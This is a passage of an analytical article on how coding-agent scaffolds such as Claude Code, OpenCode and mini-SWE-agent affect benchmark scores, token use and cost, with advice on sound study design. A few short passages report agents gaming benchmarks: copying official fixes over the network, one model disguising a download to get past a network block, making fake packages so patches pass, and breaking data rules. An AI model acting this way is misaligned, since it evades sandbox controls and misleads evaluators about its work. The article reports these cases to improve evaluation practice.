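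Some of the pattern may come from a floor effect. If the weaker models could pass few of ProgramBench's tests in any scaffold, they would gain few points from OpenCode even if it helped them just as much on the log-odds scale. Qwen3.7-Max scored 51.7 with OpenCode and 42.9 without it, a difference of 8.8 points, or about 0.35 logits. The same 0.35 logits would add only 2 points to a model that scored 5. The samples are also small, particularly on GitTaskBench, where one task is worth almost 2 points. There is therefore better evidence that stronger models still gain a lot from scaffolds than that they gain more than weaker models do.

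The gain from switching scaffolds also grew with newer models in scientific programming. Synopticon Research's *Harness Effect* (2026) compares Claude Code with CORE-Agent, which Princeton researchers built for this kind of task, on the 45 paper-reproduction tasks of CORE-Bench Hard. Switching from CORE-Agent to Claude Code raised Claude Sonnet 4's score from 28.9% to 46.7% (8 more tasks) and Sonnet 4.5's from 37.8% to 62.2% (11 more tasks). Opus 4.5's score rose by 35.6 points (16 more tasks).

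The increase from 8 to 16 tasks is probably too large to be chance, but Anthropic may have fitted its newer models more closely to Claude Code, the native scaffold for all three models. If so, the growing lead reflects a better match between model and scaffold, and another developer's scaffold might not produce it. CORE-Agent may also have been a poor fit for the newer models. In Ramp's tests, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2 gained nothing on bug fixing from their native scaffold, so even a close match doesn't produce a large gain on every kind of task.

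Most of these results fit the idea that an elaborate scaffold helps most when a task is difficult for the model but within its reach. DeepSeek-V4-Pro needed only bash to fix the bugs it was capable of fixing, but it needed more support to build a whole program. If the idea is right, OpenCode's advantage on ProgramBench should shrink, in log-odds as well as in points, as the tasks become easier for later models. Nobody has tested this yet. Even if the advantage shrinks, scaffolds might not become less important in practice, because people tend to give better agents harder work.

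## What scaffolds do to cost

Two scaffolds can solve about the same number of tasks with the same model but cost quite different amounts to run. In the most careful comparison, costs differ by anywhere from a few percent to a factor of about four, and the cheapest scaffold for one model is often not the cheapest for another. Some published gaps are much larger, but the best-known gap, which is fortyfold, is probably mostly an artifact of how one scaffold counts tokens.

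### Where the tokens go

A language model remembers nothing between calls, so the scaffold has to send it everything it needs at every step. Part of this is the preamble, which contains the system prompt and the tool descriptions and stays the same throughout the run. The rest is mainly the history of earlier actions and their output, which grows with every step. If the preamble has P tokens, each step adds g tokens to the history and the run takes n steps, the total input is roughly:

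n × P + g × n(n − 1)/2

The second term grows with the square of the number of steps, because the scaffold resends the accumulated history at each step. Doubling the number of steps therefore roughly quadruples the number of history tokens.

Liu and Han measured preambles of about 16,600 tokens in Claude Code, 7,000 in OpenCode and 800 in mini-SWE-agent. The top half of this table combines these counts with their figures for DeepSeek-V4-Flash on the 45 hard tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The bottom half applies the formula.

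| | Claude Code | mini-SWE-agent | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preamble (tokens) | 16,600 | 800 | 7,000 |
| Added to the history per step | 1,308 | 1,037 | 1,116 |
| Steps per task | 104 | 141 | 88 |
| Preamble tokens over the run | 1.7 million | 0.1 million | 0.6 million |
| History tokens over the run | 7.0 million | 10.2 million | 4.3 million |
| Total input | 8.7 million | 10.3 million | 4.9 million |

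The totals are rough and probably too low, because the formula treats every run as average in length and the longest runs use a disproportionate share of the tokens. But mini-SWE-agent, the lightest scaffold, also used the most tokens with this model in Liu and Han's measurements. It took 36% more steps than Claude Code, which nearly doubled its input. With Claude Code's 104 steps, it would have needed only about 5.6 million input tokens.

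When a prompt begins with the same text as a recent one, the provider can reuse stored results instead of processing that text again, and it charges less for this "cached" input. Most of an agent's input qualifies. In the agent sessions that *Re-Reading Is Not Free* (2026) analyzed, cached input made up 94.75% of all tokens and the model's output only 0.36%. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran eight models in OpenHands for *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* and found that input accounts for most of the cost even with the discount.

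Vendors discount cached input by different amounts. The vendor of GLM-5.3-Flash charges 28.7% of the full price for it, and DeepSeek charges 3.3%. At DeepSeek's prices, mini-SWE-agent cost 4% more per task than Claude Code, even though mini-SWE-agent's histories were longer. At the other vendor's prices, the same runs would have cost about a quarter more in mini-SWE-agent than in Claude Code.

A scaffold can also lose the discount by accident if it puts changing text, such as the time, near the start of the prompt, because the provider can't reuse anything after that point. *Does your harness matter more than your model?*, from the research institute imec, describes a fault of this kind in one release of Claude Code. In that release, 30% of the input was cached, compared with 97% in a repaired release. At the prices above, the fault would multiply the cost of input by about 2.6 with the GLM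 vendor and by 12 with DeepSeek.

Sending the model less text doesn't always save money. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026) cites an experiment in which removing 38.4% of the tokens in tool output raised the cost by 6.8%, because the agent took extra steps to find the missing information again.

### The same model at up to four times the price

Liu and Han calculated the cost of each run from its token counts and the vendor's list prices. These are the average costs per task, in dollars for Claude Opus 5.5 and in yuan for the other models. The figures for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Claude Opus 5.5 come from first runs only, and the others cover two runs.

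| Model and tasks | Claude Code | mini-SWE-agent | OpenCode | Highest ÷ lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3-Flash, hard | 1.95 | 1.02 | 0.54 | 3.6 |
| HY4-Preview, hard | 2.64 | 3.67 | 2.02 | 1.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, hard | 0.98 | 1.02 | 0.66 | 1.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, hard | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.41 | 1.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, larger set | 0.143 | 0.148 | 0.147 | 1.03 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, hard | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 1.08 |

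Each scaffold is the most expensive with at least one model. The small cost ratios between scaffolds could easily be due to chance, since a rerun alone changed the cost of HY4-Preview in OpenCode from 2.41 to 1.63 yuan. The gap with GLM-5.3-Flash is much less likely to be due to chance, because the ratio was 3.2 in the first run and 4.0 in the second, with the scaffolds in the same order.

With GLM-5.3-Flash, Claude Code took 88 steps per task and sent about 75,000 tokens at each step, while OpenCode took 55 steps and sent about 35,000. In total, Claude Code sent 6.6 million input tokens per task and OpenCode sent 1.9 million. Claude Code's larger preamble explains only part of the difference per step. Claude Code also seems to keep the model's earlier reasoning in the history, although Liu and Han inferred this from the token counts.

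Claude Code cost more than three times as much as OpenCode but did not perform detectably better, passing 41 of 90 attempts to OpenCode's 36. If the difference is real, each additional solution cost about 25 yuan, far less than a programmer's time. A team with a small bill might reasonably prefer Claude Code if further runs confirmed its lead.

A single default setting can affect cost as much as the rest of the scaffold's design. Liu and Han also ran Claude Opus 5 in a year-old release of Claude Code, which does not turn on extended thinking by default. The older release cost 44% as much to run as the current one and solved 34 of the 45 hard tasks, compared with 35 or 36 for the current one.

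imec found a similar dependence on the model when it ran Codex, Claude Code and Pi on 64 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro. With GLM-5.3-Flash, the three scaffolds solved 32 or 33 tasks each, but renting the processors cost about $23 for Codex and $45 for each of the others. With Qwen3.8-27B, the cost was $9 to $10 in all three. imec paid by the hour, so Codex was cheaper with GLM because it finished in half the time. The comparison flatters Pi, because imec left out runs in which Pi's agents repeated themselves until a four-hour limit stopped them. Dan and colleagues also found that the effect depends on the model: Pi halved Kimi K3's token use, but GLM-5.3 used 3.5 to 3.7 million tokens per solved task in every scaffold.

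### Is the fortyfold difference real?

Vats and Golev (2026) report a much larger gap in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*. They ran two models in three open-source scaffolds (Goose, OpenHands and OpenCode) on 50 command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench Pro, chosen at random within categories. The scaffolds had nearly identical instructions and a 15-minute limit per task. Goose and OpenHands also had a 40-turn limit, which OpenCode did not support.

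| Scaffold | Model | Pass rate | Tokens per solved task | Average turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goose | Qwen 3.6 Plus | 48% | 28,142 | 18.0 |
| Goose | MiniMax M2.5 | 38% | 36,950 | 25.3 |
| OpenHands | Qwen 3.6 Plus | 50% | 841,201 | 26.0 |
| OpenHands | MiniMax M2.5 | 46% | 843,286 | 24.2 |
| OpenCode | Qwen 3.6 Plus | 50% | 1,147,740 | 21.7 |
| OpenCode | MiniMax M2.5 | 46% | 1,546,977 | 27.5 |

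With the same model, the scaffolds' pass rates differ by 0 to 8 percentage points, but OpenCode appears to use about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose. The 8-point gap has a 95% interval from 0 to 18 points, so the experiment can't show that the scaffolds perform equally well. The paper's counts of solved tasks don't quite match its pass rates. By those counts, Goose solved 34% of tasks with MiniMax and OpenCode solved 44%, so the largest gap would be 10 points.

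The token figures for Goose are hard to believe. With Qwen, it solved 24 of 50 tasks at 28,142 tokens per solved task, which works out to about 13,500 tokens per attempted task, or 750 per turn. With MiniMax, the figure is under 600 per turn. But every call must include the instructions, the tool descriptions, the task and the history so far. In Liu and Han's tests, even mini-SWE-agent's first call had about 1,400 tokens, and later calls had far more.

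Goose reports a single token total for input and output combined, and that total may be the size of the last call instead of the sum over all calls. If so, and if the average call was 50% to 100% of that size, OpenCode would have used roughly 2 to 5 times as many tokens as Goose. This is a guess about what Goose counts, but some error of this kind seems very likely.

The scaffolds count tokens differently, as Vats and Golev acknowledge. They argue that the ratio is still robust because it uses totals, but that would help only if the totals measured the same thing. Their confidence intervals don't account for the difference in counting either, because the intervals cover only the choice of tasks. Vats and Golev also suggest that 40 times the tokens means about 40 times the bill, which ignores the discount on cached input.

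Idle turns, in which the agent neither edits a file nor runs a new command, have been proposed as a partial explanation for OpenCode's token use, but they can account for only about a tenth of it. OpenCode averaged about two idle turns per task out of more than 20 turns, while Goose averaged 0.2 to 0.3 idle turns.

The comparison between OpenCode and OpenHands is more trustworthy because both report input, output and cached tokens. OpenCode used 1.4 times as many tokens per solved task as OpenHands with Qwen and 1.8 times as many with MiniMax, although the intervals overlap.

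The paper also points out that a wrong patch that looks finished takes a reviewer more effort than an admission of failure, and that token counts don't include this effort. OpenHands submitted 14 wrong solutions across the two models, while Goose and OpenCode more often stopped without a solution or ran out of time.

Liu and Han's *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (2026) reports an even larger ratio, with one model using 139 times as many tokens in its worst scaffold as in its best. The experiment had only one task, so it is weak evidence about a typical workload.

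### Long projects and stuck agents

Scaffold costs can also diverge on long projects. Peng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Lolbench*, gave agents 100 written proposals for major changes to large open-source projects. The human developers' versions changed about 5,500 lines on average. These are the results for Claude Opus 5, with averages per task:

| Scaffold | Tasks solved | Turns | Input tokens | Generated tokens | Cost |
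|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 14 | 166 | 17.7 million | 152,000 | $15.30 |
| OpenCode | 10 | 148 | 30.3 million | 140,000 | $18.60 |
| Pi | 13 | 204 | 34.1 million | 714,000 | $39.70 |
| mini-SWE-agent | 14 | 211 | 40.7 million | 752,000 | $43.60 |

Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent solved the same number of tasks, but mini-SWE-agent cost 2.8 times as much and took 3.2 times as long. Claude Code also completed more of the proposals' sections, 26.3% compared with 20.5%.

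Minimal scaffolds are not consistently more expensive on long projects. With Opus 5, mini-SWE-agent generated five times as many tokens as Claude Code, although the number of turns differed by only 27%. Pi shows nearly the same pattern even though it has dedicated file tools. The cost gap was smaller with Kimi K3, where mini-SWE-agent cost 1.3 times as much as Claude Code, and it reversed with DeepSeek V4 Flash, where mini-SWE-agent cost less than half as much. Opus 5 may have reasoned at greater length because of how Pi and mini-SWE-agent connect to it.

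The choice of model affected dollar cost much more than the choice of scaffold. Four models ran on every scaffold, and within each scaffold the most expensive of them cost 12 to 37 times as much per task as the cheapest. For each of the six models, the most expensive scaffold cost 1.3 to 2.8 times as much as the cheapest. Much of the difference between models comes from their prices per token, but models also vary in how many tokens they use. Bai and colleagues found that, in OpenHands, Kimi-K2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 used on average over 1.5 million more tokens per task than GPT-5.

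Waste is greatest when a weak model gets stuck and the scaffold lets it continue. *SWE-Effi* (Fan, Vasilevski and colleagues, 2025) tested five scaffolds with three inexpensive models on 50 SWE-bench Verified tasks. With GPT-4o mini, SWE-agent made 181 model calls per task, used 8.1 million input tokens and solved 10% of the tasks. Its failed attempts used over four times as many resources as its successes. With Qwen3-32B, the same scaffold made 36 calls, used 0.44 million input tokens and solved 28%.

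Agentless with GPT-4o mini used 29,000 input tokens per task and solved 26% of tasks. It used so few because its fixed pipeline does not keep resending a growing history. Including output, SWE-agent needed about 370 times as many tokens per solved task. Scaffolds can therefore differ in token use by a factor of hundreds, but this comparison is between a pipeline and an agent loop, using a model that handled the loop badly. Agentless also spent more time on local computation, at 889 seconds per task compared with 138 for SWE-agent.

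To combine success and token use in one score, the paper plots the share of tasks solved within each token budget, up to 2 million tokens per task, and takes the average height of the curve. An agent that solves tasks with fewer tokens scores higher than one that solves just as many with more. SWE-agent scores 21.8 with Qwen3-32B and 5.1 with GPT-4o mini.

### Do scaffolds explain more of price-performance than models?

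*Just a Wrapper?*, by Gundlach, Brown and colleagues, makes the strongest claim for scaffolds, finding that they explain more of the variation in price-performance than models do. It uses the scores and costs of 18 models on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, where most benchmarks involve work other than bug fixing and most comparisons are between a general scaffold and one designed for the benchmark.

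A regression of each score, in log-odds, on the logarithm of its price and the benchmark accounted for about 52% of the variation. Adding a separate effect for each scaffold improved the fit more than adding one for each model. Adding both, in either order, gave similar results.

This result is compatible with models dominating resolve rates, because the method controls for price. Suppose model A solves 70% of tasks at $10 each and model B solves 50% at $1, and that this is the usual improvement for a tenfold increase in price. The regression would credit the whole 20-point gap to price and none to the models, since neither is unusually good for what it costs. A team that needs the most tasks solved would still be right to choose A. (Controlling for price can also hide part of a scaffold's effect, if the scaffold raises scores by using more tokens.)

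The comparison also favors scaffolds because most of those in the data ran on only one benchmark, so the regression could fit each one's effect to that benchmark. But the regression gave each model a single effect across all the benchmarks, which can't capture a model that is good at programming but bad at browsing. When Hardy and colleagues allowed for such differences on the same leaderboard, without controlling for price, they could not tell whether models or scaffolds varied more.

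Gundlach and colleagues also report that a specialized scaffold can match the general one's accuracy at as little as one-hundredth of the cost. The figure comes from curves showing the best accuracy available at each price in each scaffold, so it may compare different models. Such savings are also far from typical. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* reports that the general scaffold was cheaper in 20 of 24 comparisons on three benchmarks where the same models ran in both kinds of scaffold, though it was also less accurate.

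They call the post a first pass and say Claude Opus carried out and reviewed the data analysis under their guidance. The main finding is plausible for this mixture of tasks, but it is weak evidence about ordinary coding scaffolds, which probably differ less.

The results from Peng and colleagues show buyers the difference between cost and price-performance. Replacing Opus 5 with DeepSeek V4 Flash in Claude Code would cut the cost per task from $15.30 to $1.40, but the number of solved tasks would fall from 14 to none. Moving Opus 5 from mini-SWE-agent to Claude Code would cut the cost by almost two-thirds without changing the number of tasks solved.

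## How to compare scaffold designs apart from their models

When a team announces that its agent architecture is better, it could mean any of these things:

- The complete agent beats a rival agent. One fair test of the two agents can show this.
- The new scaffold raises a particular model's score. To show this, the tester has to run that model in both the new scaffold and an established one.
- The new scaffold helps models in general. This takes several models, each run in both scaffolds.
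- A particular design idea, such as a second agent that reviews every patch, causes the gain. The tester also has to run the new scaffold with the idea removed.

A leaderboard score is evidence only about the complete agent, so it can't support a claim about a design idea without further experiments.

### What changes besides the design

A difference in benchmark scores doesn't show which scaffold is better if the models also differ. *Harness Engineering* discusses an example from SWE-bench Verified, on which Mini-SWE-agent reportedly scores over 74% and the far larger Codex reportedly scores 69.1%. The study does not conclude that simple scaffolds beat complex ones, because the models, test runs and configurations all differ.

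Any of the following could have changed along with the design:

| What changed | Example of how much it can matter |
|---|---|
| Model | GPT-5.6 Sol beat GPT-5 by 27 points in mini-SWE-agent |
| Reasoning effort | Turning off thinking cost Qwen3.6-35B-A3B 11 points in mini-SWE-agent (Liu and Han) |
| Attempts and patch selection | One agent solved 34.4% of tasks per attempt, but 52.9% at least once in five attempts (Bjarnason and colleagues) |
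| Scaffold version | Repeat submissions with the same model and scaffold names typically ranged over 5.4 points (Liu and colleagues) |
| Adapter | OpenClaw scored over 50 points higher with a full adapter than with a bare one |
| Time limit | Counting every timeout as a failure would have cost Gemini 3.8 Flash 10 points (Dan and colleagues) |
| Network access | Attempts that fetched the official fix passed 96% of the time, against 71% for attempts that never used the network (Liu and Han) |

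The 11-point loss is five tasks out of 45, so chance may explain part of it. In Claude Code and OpenCode, turning off thinking raised the same model's score by 2 to 3 points, so a change in effort may not affect two scaffolds equally. The 52.9% figure holds only if the scaffold always recognizes a correct patch when it has one. A real selection step would probably score between 34.4% and 52.9%.

The network comparison is also an imperfect estimate, because agents may have looked up fixes on different kinds of task. But network access clearly affected some models more than others. The DeepSeek and Qwen models fetched the fix in 71% of attempts, while Claude models did so in under 1% (4 of 445).

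The 8-point lead in the invented example could come entirely from the newer model, and the new scaffold could even be worse than the old one. The new scaffold could also be better than the lead suggests if the older agent had more attempts or a longer time limit.

### Building a sound study

A study of a new scaffold design should include at least three scaffolds: the new one, the same one without the idea its builders credit for its performance, and a mature rival. The second is needed because a new scaffold usually differs from its rival in dozens of ways, so comparing only those two wouldn't isolate the effect of that idea.

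Each scaffold then runs with the same models, perhaps four that differ in strength and developer. At least one should be a model the builders didn't use while developing the scaffold. The tasks have to leave room for improvement, so models near the ceiling on Verified need harder tasks.

A model's name may not be enough to identify it, because a hosting service can switch to a compressed version without changing the name. Arjmandi checked the served model's identifier before every batch of scored runs and used a single company to host the open-weight model.

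The adapters should be equally complete. In every scaffold, the agent should edit files with its own tools, and the adapter should generate the patch. Some problems appear only with particular scaffolds. OpenCode downloads its search program on first use, which fails offline, so Liu and Han installed it in advance. Dan and colleagues had to repair some task containers before Pi and OpenCode would install. Even then, these scaffolds put a different version of Node, a program that runs JavaScript, where agents would find it. In 13 attempts, the agent rebuilt a component with that version and the grader crashed. The tester should count such crashes and unusable patches separately for each scaffold before interpreting any gap between scaffolds.

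Budgets are harder to equalize because a scaffold's stopping rule is part of its design. The tester should leave that rule unchanged and set the same maximum time and spending for every scaffold. Reasoning effort should also match. If the new scaffold makes five attempts and selects one patch, the rival should get the same number of attempts and a comparable selection step, unless selection is the idea under test.

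The tester also has to decide in advance how to grade runs that reach the time limit. Gemini 3.8 Flash reached the 50-minute limit on 78 of the 642 tasks in SWE-Bench Pro V2, and the patches it had written by then passed on 65 of them. The tester can grade the existing patch, which measures whether the agent found a fix, or count the timeout as a failure, which measures whether it finished in time. Either rule is reasonable, as long as the tester reports how often each scaffold ran out of time.

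Retries can also skew a comparison. In their comparison of three scaffolds, Dan and colleagues reran every failed attempt that had hit the time limit or crashed for technical reasons. They applied this rule to every combination of scaffold and model, but a slower scaffold would still time out more often and so get more retries.

The safest network rule is to block all traffic except to the model. An instruction in the prompt isn't enough. Liu and Han moved their restriction from the prompt to the network after finding the copied fixes. The tester also has to remove later commits from the repository and disable web search tools that run on the provider's servers. Agents may try to get around the block. In one run, Gemini disguised a download request as traffic to the model, but the block stopped it.

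Blocking the network makes it more important to grade patches in a fresh container. Some agents that couldn't download a missing package made a fake one, and their solutions passed in the agents' own containers but failed in a fresh one with only the patch applied. Before the study starts, the grader should accept the developers' own fix on every task and reject an empty patch. Dan and colleagues checked both, but their scaffold comparison, unlike their main results, graded patches in the containers that the agents had used, so solutions that relied on fake packages could have passed.

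Every combination should run at least twice. For each task, the tester averages each scaffold's outcomes and subtracts one average from the other, then uses these differences to calculate a confidence interval across tasks. Liu and Han handle repeated runs this way. Before the first scored run, the tester should record the main comparison and the smallest difference that would matter. Arjmandi described the study as preregistered in an earlier version of the paper, but later corrected this because the plan existed only in the project's own dated files.

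Testers should report cost alongside the score, since Peng and colleagues found that scaffolds that solve equally many tasks can differ almost threefold in price. Token logs are easy to misread because some software includes cached tokens in its input count and some lists them separately. Arjmandi at first treated all logs alike, which overstated the neutral scaffold's cost by a factor of roughly 5 to 8. With Claude Opus 4.8, the corrected cost per solved task was 1.3 to 1.6 times that of the native scaffold. This ratio is still uncertain because 58 runs have no usage record, and their cost could move it anywhere from 0.7 to 2.3. The tester should compare the calculated total with the provider's bill.

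### How large the study has to be

By Liu and Han's calculation, one run of each scaffold on 447 tasks detects a true difference of 5.2 points four times in five, if the runs disagree on 14% of tasks. The number of tasks needed grows with the inverse square of the difference, so 5 points takes:

447 × (5.2 / 5)² ≈ 483 tasks

SWE-bench Verified has 492 tasks that work offline, so running each scaffold once on nearly the whole benchmark is just enough to compare the scaffolds on one model.

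A second run of each scaffold helps considerably. If most disagreements are due to chance, as the similar flip rates for reruns and scaffold swaps suggest, two runs on 492 tasks are worth about as much as one run on 984. The detectable difference falls to:

5.2 × √(447 / 984) ≈ 3.5 points

The extra precision helps when testing whether the scaffold improves one model more than another. That comparison subtracts one gain from another, which doubles the variance, so the smallest detectable difference between two gains is 3.5 × √2, or about 5 points. With only one run per combination, it would be about 7 points.

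Testing four models in three scaffolds, with two runs on each of 492 tasks, takes 11,808 attempts. The nine-combination experiment by Zhang and colleagues cost $216 in total, at most $0.24 per attempt. At that rate, the 11,808 attempts would cost under $3,000. Dan and colleagues spent an average of $2.90 per task on their Claude Code runs, and at that rate the total would be about $34,000. A team with less money could test two models in two scaffolds with a third of the attempts, but it would learn much less about whether the gain is general.

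These numbers depend on the flip rate, so it makes sense to measure that rate first by rerunning one combination of model and scaffold. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, two runs disagreed on only about 7% of tasks, and at that rate one run per scaffold on 445 tasks could detect a difference of 3.7 points. Testing four models also creates four chances of a false alarm, and correcting for this somewhat raises the smallest detectable difference.

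Researchers often have to run smaller studies than they planned. Arjmandi planned about 120 tasks with three runs each but used 80 tasks with two runs each in the main comparisons. The smallest difference the study was designed to detect rose to about 12 points, so the study had little chance of finding a 5-point advantage for either scaffold.

### Two cheaper designs

Running every model in every scaffold becomes expensive as new ones appear. Bulut suggests two ways to economize.

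One approach, already common, is to run every model in the same reference scaffold. For example, *CrossSWE* (2026), which tests agents on work that spans several repositories, runs five models in mini-SWE-agent 2.4.6, each with high reasoning effort and a limit of 300 steps and $10 per task. This is a sound way to compare the models in that scaffold, but it provides no evidence about other scaffolds.

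The reverse is to run a fixed panel of models in every new scaffold. With a panel of three models, a scaffold builder could show a gain over earlier scaffolds and whether all three models share it. This design is better for testing claims about architecture, but it can't show how much the scaffold would help next year's models. Builders may also tune their scaffolds to the panel. Testers will have to replace models over time, because providers withdraw some and strong ones eventually solve nearly all the tasks. Each replacement has to overlap with the old panel for a while, or the new results won't be comparable with earlier ones.

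The two designs work well together. With 20 models and 10 scaffolds, a full crossed design has 200 combinations. Running all 20 models in a reference scaffold and a panel of three in each of the other nine takes 47. The results allow rough predictions for the other 153, with errors of perhaps 4 to 7 points if the combinations behave like those on the public leaderboards. They can help a team decide which combinations to test, but they can't establish a 5-point advantage.

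### What leaderboards record

Many past submissions can't be used for either comparison because their records don't clearly identify a single model. Only 61 of the 134 Verified submissions that Liu and colleagues examined (46%) have exactly one usable model tag. The tags are also inconsistent, with "Claude-sonnet-4" and "claude-4-sonnet" used for the same model and some entries giving a web address instead of a model name. In Bulut's later set of 166 runs, 34 have no disclosed model and 23 use several.

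Two submissions with the same model and scaffold names aren't necessarily the same agent. Bulut tried to predict the results of repeat submissions from an earlier run with matching names, but only 58% of the new results fell inside intervals that should have contained 95% of them. Differences in scaffold version, prompt or number of attempts may explain this, along with ordinary variation between runs.

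Some result files are wrong. Bulut found a Gemini 3 Pro run with a reported score of 69.6%, although its file marks every task as unresolved. Including this run and another faulty one would have increased the estimated pair variance more than fivefold, and an analyst could have mistaken the errors for a strong interaction between models and scaffolds.

Liu and colleagues propose a standard record for each submission that lists the model, scaffold, version, number of attempts and any change to the grader. This would take little effort and would fix much of the problem, but it wouldn't make close rankings meaningful. They compared each of the top thirty submissions on Verified with the next and found no significant difference in any of the 29 pairs.

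Zhang and colleagues want much fuller disclosure. Their "Harness Card" has seven parts:

- **Execution:** the container, network access, and limits on time and steps
- **Tools:** the list of tools, their format and their error messages
- **Context:** the size limit, and how the scaffold shortens or retrieves history
- **Scheduling:** the agent loop, retries and stopping rule
- **Observability:** the logs and other records kept
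- **Verification:** checks on the model's output and the final patch
- **Governance:** permissions and points where a human must approve an action

The card would make experiments easier to repeat and would immediately reveal some unfair comparisons, such as those between agents with different step limits. It still needs explicit fields for reasoning effort and the scaffold's release number. Companies with closed scaffolds may also refuse to fill in some parts.

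If two agents use different models and their cards differ in six places, a reader has seven possible causes for a difference in scores and no way to choose among them. Zhang and colleagues are therefore too optimistic when they say that a reader with two cards could tell whether the model, the scaffold or their interaction caused the difference. Finding the cause still takes an experiment, and disclosure helps people design the right one.

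They do recommend such experiments. A valid comparison either uses one disclosed scaffold for all models or varies both model and scaffold, running at least two models in each of at least two scaffolds. When both vary, they suggest counting how often two models swap rank between scaffolds. This happened in six of nine comparisons in their own experiment, which they cite as evidence that model and scaffold interact. But six is the most that three models and three scaffolds can produce, and chance alone would produce it almost half the time if the models were equally good and no scores tied. Three of the six reversals also depend on a gap of half a percentage point, or one attempt out of 200. A count of reversals should therefore be reported with a confidence interval for each score gap.

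### Does it matter, if people buy whole agents?

One objection to separating the effects of the model and the scaffold is that nobody uses either alone, so the separation has no practical use. Vats and Golev argue that evaluations should treat the pair as the unit. Zhang and colleagues agree that people use agents as pairs, but reply that readers can't use a score to rank models unless they know what the scaffold contributed.

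For a buyer choosing between finished products, the objection is mostly right. The buyer should test each complete agent on its own kind of work, as both Bulut and Liu et al. advise, and doesn't need to know why one wins. A small trial reveals only large differences. With 100 tasks, one run of each agent and the 14% disagreement rate used above, the smallest detectable gap is about 11 points. If the agents are closer than that, cost or convenience may be a better basis for choosing.

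Some buyers don't need a ranking. On the flight-delay task, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka found that taking the best of three attempts reliably improved the result, although three attempts were far too few to show which agent was better. But the buyer has to check the work before choosing, because ten of 312 runs broke the task's rules about data, including the seven with the highest scores.

Comparing model and scaffold separately helps buyers when they can replace one without the other. Suppose a vendor's agent beats a company's current one by 8 points, and all of the lead comes from a newer model. If the current scaffold can run that model, the company can get the improvement by changing a setting, without moving its developers to a new product. To find out where the lead comes from, the company only has to add the new model in the old scaffold to its trial.

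Researchers especially need to separate the scaffold's effect from the model's, because when they publish an architecture they are making a claim about what causes an improvement, and their readers will mostly use the idea with other models. Rombaut notes that earlier studies of agent behavior compared OpenHands running Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Prometheus running DeepSeek-V3, so any difference in how those agents searched or edited code could have come from the model or the scaffold. Rombaut suggests narrower experiments that keep the model fixed, such as giving two agents the same tools but different control loops, or the same loop but different ways of shortening the history.
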